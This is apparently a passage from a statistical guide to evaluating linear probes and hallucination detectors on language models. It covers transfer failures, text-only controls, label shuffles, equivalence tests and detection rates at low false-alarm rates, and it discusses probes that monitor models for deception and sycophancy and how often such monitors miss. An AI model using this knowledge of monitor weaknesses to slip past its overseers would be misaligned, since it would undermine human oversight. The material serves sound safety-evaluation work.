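With 50 cases in each class, the team should collect more data before asking why the probe failed. With 250 per class, noise can't explain the failure, although the true AUROC could still be 0.55. The drop from 0.85 is well established. If the first test was equally large, the drop is 0.32, give or take 0.06.

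### Does a probe trained on the new data succeed?

The team can next fit a new probe on labelled examples from the new dataset. Five-fold cross-validation lets the team use all 500 answers for both fitting and testing. If the new probe also fails, the activations may contain no signal. If it succeeds, the activations contain information that correlates with the labels and that the old probe did not use.

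The two scores together indicate how different the old and new rules are. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) shows, for simple linear networks, that a probe transfers to the extent that the direction separating the classes in the old data aligns with the one in the new data. The alignment α is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they point opposite ways. If each class forms a round, normally distributed cloud of the same width, the transferred probe's score is

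AUROC = Φ(αd/√2),

where d is the distance between the class means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A target-trained probe has α = 1, so a score of 0.80 implies that d/√2 is 0.84. The transferred probe's 0.53 then implies an α of about 0.09, or directions about 85 degrees apart. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so this is only a rough guide.

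A check that takes less work is to keep the old training data and change only the layer. When Kumar refitted transferred deception probes at the layer that worked best for the target, the average score fell by 0.048 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The choice of layer therefore did not explain those failures.

A target-trained probe can fail even when the signal is present. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) fitted probes on Wikipedia text to predict a measure of output quality that the model's confidence does not explain. On web text, these probes kept between 45 and 75 percent of their original partial correlation, while probes fitted on web text failed for most models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the transferred probe had a partial correlation of 0.191 and the target-trained one −0.029. The paper attributes these failures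 to noisier training labels on web text. The team in the invented case can check for a similar problem by refitting the old probe on only 400 of its original examples, the number available to each target-trained probe. If its in-distribution score falls from 0.85 to 0.60, a failure with 400 new examples is only weak evidence that the signal is missing.

A probe's success is also ambiguous, because the probe can learn the quirks of its training dataset. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports probe scores of at least 0.998 on 400 statements about capitals, chemical symbols, books and planets. The statements come from lists of 78 facts. One true and one false statement per fact would give only 156 statements, so the dataset must reuse facts. Aiersilan balanced the training and test sets by class but describes no step to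 keep each fact in only one of them. The probes could therefore have scored this high partly by recognizing statements they had already seen.

### Does a text-only control do as well?

Aiersilan's main results come from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits (their weights stored at low precision to save memory). The question-answering part of HaluEval gives each question a supporting passage, a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The probes read the model's activations at the end of a supplied answer. The sampling methods instead had the model answer the question several times and measured how much its answers varied.

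| Detector on HaluEval | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, best layer | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Spread of attention in the first layer | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Variation in hidden states between samples | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Differences in meaning between samples | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Exact agreement between samples | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

No sampling method scored above 0.541 on any of the study's four datasets. These methods don't use the supplied answer, so they have no basis for scoring the two answers to a question differently, and their results don't show that sampling is worse than probing. Suppose the wrong answer to each of two questions is compared with the right answer to the other. If the questions have different scores, one comparison counts as 1 and the other as 0. If they have the same score, each counts as half. A wrong answer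 also ties with the right answer to its own question. The AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5 for any score computed from the question alone, however well it measures the model's uncertainty. The small departures from 0.5 presumably come from incomplete pairs or from drawing new samples for each answer.

Aiersilan recognizes the mismatch and does not blame the sampling methods. But the same design makes the 0.998 hard to interpret, because the study has no text-only control. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text-only control scored 0.98 on HaluEval, although it probably had access to the reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, including in HaluEval, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. The high scores from the first layer's attention also suggest a surface cue such as length,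 since the model has done very little processing by then. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer, but attention can also spread more widely just because there are more words.

SAPLMA works in nearly the same way as Aiersilan's linear probe, but it scored only 0.54 on HaluEval in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study, which used a larger model and prompts that contained both answers. On TruthfulQA, both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, yet Aiersilan's probe scored 0.91 and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's scored 0.66. Aiersilan paired each question's standard correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one and reported the score from the best layer. So even when a probe is trained on the target data, its score depends heavily on how researchers select and present the answers.

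Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, give a better example of a text-only control. They trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3's answers to mathematics problems were correct, and compared it with a flexible classifier that used eleven features of the model's written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often it backtracked. A linear classifier on the same features did worse, so using it as the control would have made the probe look better. Before evaluating the probe, the team decided that its AUROC had to exceed the best control's by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states.

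The probe scored 0.81 for both model sizes, while the control scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The difference was statistically significant but below the required margin. Adding the probe's score to the eleven text features improved detection, so the score contained some information that those features lacked.

The control should use only features that could not reveal the truth of an answer, such as length, punctuation and word frequency. A second large language model reading the answer might match the probe by using factual knowledge, so a match would not show that the probe relies on a shortcut. Even very simple features can be worth including. In one of the twelve combinations of dataset and model in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), output length was the best signal, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.69 for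 the best uncertainty score.

Even if the control scores as well as the probe, the two may use different information. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests this more directly by removing the part of each hidden state that word frequencies can predict. It fits that prediction on the training data alone. A probe that still works afterwards isn't relying only on word frequencies.

### Shuffled labels and random features

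Researchers often support a high probe score by showing that it falls to near chance when they shuffle the labels. What this proves depends on which labels they shuffle. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the test labels and obtained an average near 0.5, but any detector would give that result, including one that measures only length. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead shuffles the training labels, refits the probe and tests it on the true labels. This can reveal errors in the fitting procedure, such as giving the probe access to the test labels.

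Training probes on shuffled labels does not rule out shortcuts. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones. With shuffled training labels, the probes averaged 0.488 over all layers, and the team took this as confirmation that the original probes detect correctness. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including length and wording, so a probe that relied entirely on length would also fall to about 0.5. The comparison is also uneven, because the real probes' scores came from the best layer and the shuffled ones from an average over layers.

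A label shuffle is more informative when it preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a shuffle to test whether probes learn only how often the model succeeds at each position in its reasoning. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so a control probe can still learn each position's success rate but nothing else. The real probes' AUROCs exceeded the controls' by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In the invented case, the team could shuffle labels only among new answers of similar length. If the target-trained probe scored 0.80 and its control 0.78, length would be enough to explain nearly all of the probe's success.

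*Excess Separability* (2026) repeats its search over layers for each shuffle and subtracts the score of a baseline built from known nuisance features. This tests whether the best layer beats that baseline by more than would be expected by chance.

These methods derive from control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes of grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives every word a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that selectivity penalizes a probe for being able to memorize, which is not a fault in itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probed model had random weights,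 so control accuracy depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a high score, but it does not show that the information is absent.

Random-feature controls keep the true labels and replace what the probe reads. There are three common versions, and they test different things:

- **A random direction in the real activations.** In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), such directions scored about 0.5 at every layer of six models. This shows that the classes do not differ along every direction, but a direction that follows a shortcut would pass the same test.
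- **A random subset of the real neurons.** Vankadaru and colleagues found that 500 random neurons from BioMistral detected wrong medical answers with an AUROC of 0.807, against 0.769 for the full layer. The high score doesn't count against the signal, because the neurons come from the trained model. It suggests that many neurons carry the signal and that the full-layer probe overfitted.
- **An untrained copy of the model.** An untrained language model still receives the words of the answer, so its activations can reveal length and wording but no learned knowledge. If a probe does equally well on this copy, its success is no evidence that the trained model knows anything about its errors.

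The last control, an untrained network, can perform surprisingly well. In a simulation from *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a linear readout recovered two hidden quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network only about 100 units wide. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) found the same problem in models of brain recordings. On one dataset, the pretrained model scored 0.793 and untrained copies averaged 0.691, so chance was the wrong baseline. In another comparison, the untrained copies outscored the pretrained model, at about 0.67 to 0.57.

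### Does the sign hold across seeds and subgroups?

The AUROC of 0.53 may be a weighted average of scores above and below 0.5 on different kinds of wrong answer, just as the overall scores for Ghost and Flickering errors were weighted averages. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) proves that when negatives are divided into kinds, those kinds can have any AUROCs whose weighted average equals the overall AUROC. The same holds for kinds of positives. If two kinds of wrong answer are equally common, for example, an overall AUROC of 0.53 could combine 1.00 on one kind with 0.06 on the other.

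Suppose the probe scores 0.78 on errors about dates and 0.28 on errors about names, with 125 errors of each kind. A useless detector would score between 0.44 and 0.56 on either kind, so both results differ clearly from chance. This would be strong evidence against a missing signal and would favor the explanation that the probe reads the wrong feature. If the scores were 0.55 and 0.51, the split would not help separate the explanations. The team should choose the groups before looking at the scores, since some split will show a large difference by luck. Darshan and colleagues test a difference between two kinds of error by randomly reassigning the errors to the two kinds 2,000 times while leaving the detector's scores unchanged.

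Refitting the probe with different seeds gives similar evidence. If ten refits all score between 0.51 and 0.55 on the new data, the average describes them well. If they range from 0.30 to 0.75, some directions in the activations separate the new classes, but the training data do not determine which class the probe will score higher.

A stable sign may still depend on how researchers trained the probe. Subhnil and colleagues compared incorrect solutions that one step had made unrecoverable with incorrect solutions that another attempt could have fixed. Their main probe gave the unrecoverable solution the higher score in 76 percent of pairs. A second probe, trained differently on the same layers, did so in only 40 percent. The probes differed in several respects, so the team could not attribute the reversal to the labels alone.

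### Does the score follow the size of the shift?

A detector of unfamiliar inputs should have a higher AUROC as the inputs become less familiar. If its AUROC is about 0.5 on a near shift and 0.90 on a far one, the detector works and the near-shift benchmark is hard for it. If its AUROC is about 0.5 on both, either the detector's score contains no information about familiarity or the readout is faulty.

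A larger shift should usually lower the score of a probe that detects wrong answers, such as the one in the invented case. Testing this requires changing one property of the data at a time, as Mishra and colleagues did with probes trained on MedQA's medical exam questions. Those probes had an average in-distribution AUROC of 0.775 across four models.

| Change from the training data | Average change in AUROC |
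|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | −0.03 |
| Other writing styles | −0.10 |
| Another exam dataset, MMLU-medical | −0.12 |
| Another exam dataset, MedMCQA | −0.21 |

The scores on MedMCQA were between 0.52 and 0.60, close to the invented 0.53. Specialty and style together had too little effect to explain the drop. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format, with the answers unchanged, changed the AUROC only from 0.561 to 0.559. This test is small, but it would probably have revealed an effect large enough to explain most of a 0.21 drop. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but they did not test this directly.

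Distance from the training data did not predict failure. On every surface measure used, questions the public had posted online differed more from MedQA than either exam dataset did. The probes still scored 0.695 on them with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 with Llama-3-8B, but 0.606 and 0.542 with two smaller Gemma models. When a score depends on the particular dataset and not on its distance from the training data, the likely cause is a feature specific to the training data or some property of the new test, but the pattern alone does not show which.

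### Two outcomes for the 0.53 probe

The invented team now trains a probe and a text-only control on the new data, using the same folds for both. These are two possible outcomes, with 95 percent intervals:

| | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe | 0.53 (0.48–0.58) | 0.53 (0.48–0.58) |
| Target-trained probe | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | 0.79 (0.75–0.83) |
| Text-only control | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.79 (0.75–0.83) |

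In the first outcome, the activations contain information about the labels that the text features lack. This rules out the strong claim that the signal is missing. It also rules out the small-sample explanation, since the same 500 answers were enough to reveal a good detector. The old probe may be using the wrong feature, or each dataset may have its own error signal. To choose between these explanations, the team can fit one probe on both datasets and test it on a third. A high score would mean that the datasets share a signal the old probe missed, as in the experiments where mixed fitting or a restricted set of directions improved transfer. If the joint probe works on both training datasets but fails on the third, separate signals become more likely, although a different third dataset might give another result.

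The 0.80 could still come from a shortcut the text features did not cover, such as the topic of the question. To check, the team should repeat the comparison within each topic, shuffle labels within topics, and fit the text-only control on the old dataset. If that control reaches 0.84 on the old dataset, the old probe probably learned cues in the wording, which would explain why it failed on a dataset without them.

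In the second outcome, the target-trained probe gives no reason to think that the model represents its own errors. A detector using only the wording could also reach 0.79, so the probe's score reflects how the dataset was built more than it reflects the model. The activations could still contain an error signal. Even if the two detectors' scores are moderately correlated, the true difference in AUROC could be about 0.04 in either direction.

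The team can train a third classifier on the text features and the probe's score together. If it also scores 0.79, the probe adds nothing measurable. If it scores 0.86, the probe and the text features contain different information. The team can then match right and wrong answers on length and wording, refit the target-trained probe and test it again. A score of 0.70 on the matched answers would be evidence of a signal beyond those cues. A score of 0.52 would not be, and the team could no longer say that the old probe, which scored 0.53, had missed a known signal.

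## How to report and compare weak results

The last example reported the probe's score of 0.53 with class counts, a confidence interval and two comparison scores. Many published near-chance scores lack some of these, so readers can't tell whether the detector failed or the test set was too small. Adding the missing numbers to the results section would usually resolve this, and a team can use standard statistical tests to determine what it can claim from them.

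### What to publish beside the score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. If questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, it recommends reporting the number of groups too. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. Miller's formulas are for averages such as accuracy. A table of AUROCs also needs separate counts of positives and negatives, because the smaller class limits the precision.

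*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six hallucination detectors on four small models' answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. On TruthfulQA, the models got 186 of 200 answers wrong. That left only 14 right answers to compare them with, though Cherif thought the error rate provided ample positives. On those 200 answers, a detector that guessed at random would have an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66 about 95 percent of the time. For a single model with three or four right answers, the range would be about 0.2–0.8.

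On another dataset, ARC-Challenge, the four models made only five errors in 200 answers, and SmolLM2 made all five. The detector that measures disagreement between five sampled answers scored 0.932 there, with a bootstrap interval of 0.883–0.976, but 0.778 on SmolLM2's answers alone. Together, the two scores imply that the five errors outscored about 98 percent of the other models' right answers. The detector may therefore have been separating SmolLM2 from the other models as much as wrong answers from right ones.

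The interval for test-set error and the spread over seeds belong in separate columns. The author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes questions about which source of variation an error bar covers, how authors calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. Results from a single seed, such as HalluScan's, should be labeled as such, with the seed column left empty.

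Authors should also publish the unfolded score, which is the AUROC in the direction they chose before the test. Three of HalluScan's detectors tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, and Cherif reversed them after seeing this. Because the paper names the three, a reader can undo the change by subtracting their reported AUROCs from 1. For a detector that checks claims against retrieved documents, the reversal lowered the score on all 600 answers from 0.546 to 0.454. A full list of the datasets and layers tried is just as useful, because the best score is more likely to be due to luck when it was picked from many.

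Statisticians disagree about how to calculate intervals on small tests. Miller recommends the normal approximation and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found both kinds of interval too narrow. With 100 questions, the 95 percent normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions. They simulated accuracy and F1 but not AUROC, for which the shortfall may differ. But Tasche's bootstrap intervals for AUROC were also too narrow when one class was small, so caution is reasonable with fewer than a few hundred cases.

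### Showing that a detector is below a useful level

A detector may still be useful even if its score does not differ significantly from 0.5. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing for such cases. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out an effect that large.

Suppose a team decides in advance that a detector with a true AUROC below 0.55 is of no interest. It then tests the null hypothesis that the true AUROC is 0.55 or more. With 250 cases in each class, the standard error at 0.55 is 0.026. A score of 0.50 is 1.95 standard errors below 0.55, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.026, so the team can conclude that the true AUROC is below 0.55. A score of 0.53 is only 0.78 standard errors below, with a p-value of 0.22. That score also doesn't differ significantly from 0.5,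 so the result is inconclusive. On a test of this size, the team could reject the null hypothesis only if the score were below about 0.508.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, distinguishes four possible outcomes when a researcher runs both kinds of test. In terms of AUROC, they look like this:

| Score | Cases in each class | 90 percent interval | Shown to differ from 0.5? | Shown to be below 0.55? |
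|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 50 | 0.41–0.61 | No | No |
| 0.51 | 1,000 | 0.49–0.53 | No | Yes |
| 0.53 | 5,000 | 0.52–0.54 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.58 | 1,000 | 0.56–0.60 | Yes | No |

The interval has 90 percent coverage because a one-sided test at the 5 percent level corresponds to an interval with 5 percent in each tail. The test for a difference from 0.5 uses the usual 95 percent interval.

A one-sided test against an upper bound, such as an AUROC of 0.55, is enough to decide against using a detector, but not to claim that its scores contain almost no ranking signal. A detector with an AUROC of 0.30 is far below that bound, but reversing its scores gives an AUROC of 0.70. The claim of almost no signal also requires a one-sided test against a lower bound, such as 0.45, so the 90 percent confidence interval must lie entirely between the two bounds.

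If a detector's true AUROC is 0.50, a one-sided test needs about 410 cases per class to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it is below 0.55. The two-sided version, which tests whether the AUROC is between 0.45 and 0.55, needs about 570 per class. If the true AUROC is 0.52, the one-sided test needs about 1,150 per class because 0.52 is closer to 0.55.

Neither guide gives a universal rule for choosing the bound. Tomek and colleagues want researchers to derive it from the consequences of the decision and to justify it in print. Lakens suggests that researchers without a practical threshold use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. But this allows a team with little test data to set a wide bound and then conclude that a useful detector has no practical value. For a detector that people might use, the bound should be based on how many errors the detector has to catch.

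The tests are readily available. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) describes tests that compare AUROC-type measures with any fixed value, not only chance. Tomek and colleagues introduce a free online calculator with equivalence tests for the probability that one group outscores another, which is the quantity AUROC measures.

### Two detectors on the same answers

When two detectors score the same answers, an unusually easy sample of errors tends to raise both AUROCs. A test that ignores this overstates the uncertainty in their difference. DeLong's test, the standard remedy, uses the statistic

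z = (A₁ − A₂) / √[ Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 Cov(A₁, A₂) ].

For each detector, the method computes the share of negatives that each positive outscores and the share of positives that outscore each negative. The spread of these shares gives the variance of that detector's AUROC. The covariance between the two AUROCs depends on how much the two detectors' shares vary together across the same cases.

Suppose two detectors score 0.53 and 0.51 on 250 wrong and 250 right answers.

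| Correlation between the two AUROCs | Standard error of the difference | Cases per class needed to detect a true difference of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | about 6,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | about 3,300 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | about 650 |

The last column assumes 80 percent power. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the observed difference is only 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to support ranking one detector above the other. Comparing each detector with chance doesn't justify a ranking either. On the same test, a score of 0.56 would differ significantly from 0.5 and a score of 0.53 would not, but the difference of 0.03 between them could easily be noise.

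*powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) criticizes the common rule that 100 positives and 100 negatives are enough. When the AUROC is near 0.5, a sample of that size gives a 95 percent confidence interval 0.16 wide. The paper recommends a width of at most 0.1, which requires about 260 cases per class. The sample size needed to compare two detectors also depends on how closely their scores agree, so the paper suggests resampling a small pilot dataset and counting how often DeLong's test finds a difference.

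A paired bootstrap is the main alternative. Each round draws one set of cases with replacement, calculates both AUROCs on it and records the difference. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses DeLong's test for AUROC and a paired bootstrap for the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and recall. The bootstrap is also better when several answers share a prompt, because it can resample whole prompts. It can also compare a detector's performance on two models' answers to the same questions. The models make different errors, so the labels differ, but each round can draw one set of questions and use each model's own labels.

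DeLong's test takes only one score per detector for each case, so a detector trained with several seeds has too many scores to enter directly. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (2024) trained five versions of each model, reported the mean of their AUROCs, and ran DeLong's test on their averaged predictions. The AUROC of averaged predictions can differ from the mean of the five AUROCs, so the test compared slightly different quantities from those in the results table. A bootstrap that resamples both seeds and cases avoids this mismatch, but it needs more than a few seeds.

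### Many comparisons and averages over datasets

Cherif published eight comparisons between pairs of detectors and counted a difference as significant if its 95 percent interval excluded zero. Four of the eight differences were significant by this rule. Each comparison uses nine pairs of AUROCs, one for each combination of model and dataset that had both right and wrong answers. Ordinary paired t-tests, calculated from the published effect sizes, would give the four significant differences p-values of about 0.002, 0.005, 0.007 and 0.019.

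Holm's method corrects for the number of comparisons. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on, and it stops at the first failure. Three of the four differences pass. The fourth, between disagreement among samples and semantic entropy, fails because it needed a p-value below 0.01. Six detectors can form fifteen pairs, so if Cherif chose the eight comparisons after seeing the scores, the correction should count all fifteen. Only one of the four differences would then pass the simplest correction, which requires a p-value below 0.05/15. A team can avoid much of this problem by testing whether all its detectors could have the same AUROC before it compares any pair. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* includes such a test.

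Averaging across datasets can hide inversion, as it did for Kumar's deception probes, and so can combining significance tests. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) runs DeLong's test on each dataset and then uses Stouffer's method, which adds the z-values and divides by the square root of their number. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on one dataset and 0.30 on another, with 250 cases per class in each, both results are more than seven standard errors from chance, but the z-values add up to zero if they keep their signs. A better solution, which the paper also uses, is to plot each dataset's distance from 0.5 as a separate point.

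The ranking of detectors can also depend on whether all the answers are pooled or the results are averaged over datasets. The table shows both for HalluScan. Cherif published the averages for the first two detectors, and the other averages were calculated from the published differences.

| Detector | All 600 answers pooled | Average of nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates its own answer | 0.69 | 0.63 |
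| Disagreement between samples | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Entailment model | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy, reversed | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Language model as judge, reversed | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Check against retrieved documents, reversed | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The entailment model estimates whether the available evidence supports an answer. It falls from third place to last, while the document check rises from last to third. The share of wrong answers ranges from 2.5 percent on ARC-Challenge to 93 percent on TruthfulQA, so a pooled score depends heavily on how well a detector tells the datasets apart.

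The entailment model scored 0.62 on TruthfulQA and 0.41 on a third dataset, Natural Questions. It could be useless as a detector on both, because 0.62 is within the chance range for a test with 14 right answers and 0.41 is at the edge of the range for Natural Questions. It could also work on TruthfulQA and be inverted on Natural Questions.

### What a weak AUROC catches

A monitor that checks every answer can usually afford only a low false-alarm rate. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the share of positives caught at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is

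Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 1 percent of negatives.

| AUROC | Positives caught at 1 percent false alarms | Share of alarms that are correct if 1 percent of cases are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.55 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.60 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 11% |
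| 0.90 | 30% | 23% |

If 1,000 of 100,000 answers are wrong, a detector with an AUROC of 0.55 that flags 1% of the correct answers would raise 990 false alarms and catch about 16 wrong answers. Flagging answers at random at the same rate would catch 10.

Real scores are rarely normally distributed, so the true detection rate can be far from the formula's prediction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). Some probes used logistic regression, and others used the direction from the average negative activation to the average positive one. The probes took either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens as input. For each probe and dataset, Bajwa and Poesio report the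 AUROC and the share of positives caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The last column below shows the share predicted by the normal formula.

| OOD test and probe | AUROC | Caught | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, two datasets pooled: difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Deception, role-play only: logistic regression, last token | 0.554 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| High stakes: difference of means, all tokens | 0.737 | 2.3% | 7.6% |
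| High stakes: logistic regression, last token | 0.686 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Sycophancy: difference of means, all tokens | 0.802 | 1.8% | 13% |
| Sycophancy: difference of means, last token | 0.879 | 20% | 25% |

On the high-stakes data, the probe with the higher AUROC caught less than half as many positives as the other probe at a 1 percent false positive rate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas that detection rate depends on the few negatives with the highest scores. A probe can rank most cases well and still give its highest scores to negatives.

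Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC as their main measure because monitoring depends on the ranking and no threshold is comparable across probes or datasets. That is a good reason to report AUROC, but a monitor still needs a threshold. The all-token sycophancy probe's AUROC of 0.802 looks respectable, but the probe would miss 98 percent of cases at this false-alarm rate.

The detection rate also has sampling error. The role-play dataset has 371 honest and 371 deceptive answers, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate allows three false alarms. The 1.1 percent detection rate in the table corresponds to four detected deceptive answers. Its Wilson interval is 0.4 to 2.7 percent, which omits the uncertainty from setting the threshold on three or four honest answers. Bajwa and Poesio sensibly give no detection rate for datasets with fewer than 100 negatives, where a single false alarm exceeds 1 percent.

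The pooled deception score of 0.696 also combines very different results. The probe scored 0.959 on one dataset, AI Liar, and 0.669 on the role-play data. AI Liar contributes only 27 of the 398 deceptive answers, so in 87 percent of the pooled pairs both answers come from role-play. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that AI Liar was easier because its honest and deceptive answers have identical wording and differ only in the system prompt, as in the training data.

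### When precision-recall area helps

The precision-recall curve plots precision against the share of positives caught. The chance level of the area under it depends on class balance because a detector that guesses at random has, on average, a precision equal to the share of positives at every threshold. In HalluScan, guessing would give an area of about 0.93 on TruthfulQA and 0.025 on ARC-Challenge. An area of 0.90 on TruthfulQA would therefore be worse than guessing, while 0.10 on ARC-Challenge would be four times the chance level.

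F1, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, has the same problem. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.96 on TruthfulQA and 0.85 on Natural Questions. Cherif's detectors, with thresholds tuned on the same datasets, averaged 0.85 and 0.82.

Precision-recall area is useful when positives are rare, people will review only the highest-scoring cases, and the test data have the same class balance as real use. It gives more weight than AUROC to the top of the ranking, where the two high-stakes probes differed most. At the 1 percent false-alarm rate, 70 percent of the first probe's alarms and 85 percent of the second's would be correct on balanced data. If only 1 percent of cases were high-stakes, just 2.3 and 5.3 percent would be correct. Precision-recall area on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance when positives are rare, and areas from datasets with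 different class balances are not comparable.

### Are weak detectors worth combining?

The case for combining weak detectors is that their errors may cancel. Suppose k detectors each have an AUROC of A, their scores are normal with equal variance, and any two have a correlation of ρ within each class. The sum of their scores then has an AUROC of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(A) × √[ k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ] ).

Combining ten independent detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.55, would give an AUROC of 0.65, and combining 45 would give 0.80. If the detectors had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, ten would reach only 0.57, and adding more would hardly help. Detectors that use the same hidden states or the same sampled answers are unlikely to be close to independent.

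On unfamiliar data, some detectors may also be inverted. If three of the ten independent detectors have an AUROC of 0.45 instead of 0.55 on the new dataset, the combined AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.56. A team could use labelled examples from the new data to find which detectors to reverse, but with enough labels it could also train a new probe on them.

Experiments on combining signals have had mixed results. Subhnil and colleagues improved detection by adding a probe's score to features of the written reasoning, while Srey and colleagues got worse transfer when they added hidden states to their internal-variance features. HalluScan's routing system uses the predicted risk of each question to choose one of three detectors. Cherif estimates its AUROC at 0.634, below the 0.688 of the best single detector. That estimate is the average of the three detectors' AUROCs, weighted by how often the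 system would use each, and the system never adds scores together, so the result isn't evidence against combining signals.

In theory, combining detectors can help when they use different information, as a probe and a check against documents do, but there is little reason to combine several probes on neighboring layers. Either combination should beat its best member in a paired test on data not used to choose the members or their weights.

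### A model results sentence and a checklist

A complete report on the invented probe could read: "On 500 new answers (250 wrong, 250 right, one per question), the probe had an AUROC of 0.53 (95 percent interval 0.48–0.58; standard deviation over five refits 0.02). We fixed the layer and direction in advance. The AUROC does not differ significantly from 0.5, but it also does not rule out our useful level of 0.55 (one-sided p = 0.22). The probe caught 3 of the 250 wrong answers, with 2 false alarms."

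A team can check its results section against this list:

- Give the number of positives, negatives and separate prompts for every dataset.
- Print the test-set interval and the seed spread separately, and name the method behind each.
- Publish the unfolded AUROC for every dataset, layer and detector tried.
- State the smallest useful AUROC, the reason for it, and whether the data rule it out.
- Put a text-only control in the same table.
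- Compare detectors with a paired test, and correct for the number of comparisons.
- Add the detection rate at a realistic false-alarm rate, with the counts behind it.
- Print the share of positives beside any precision-recall area or F1.
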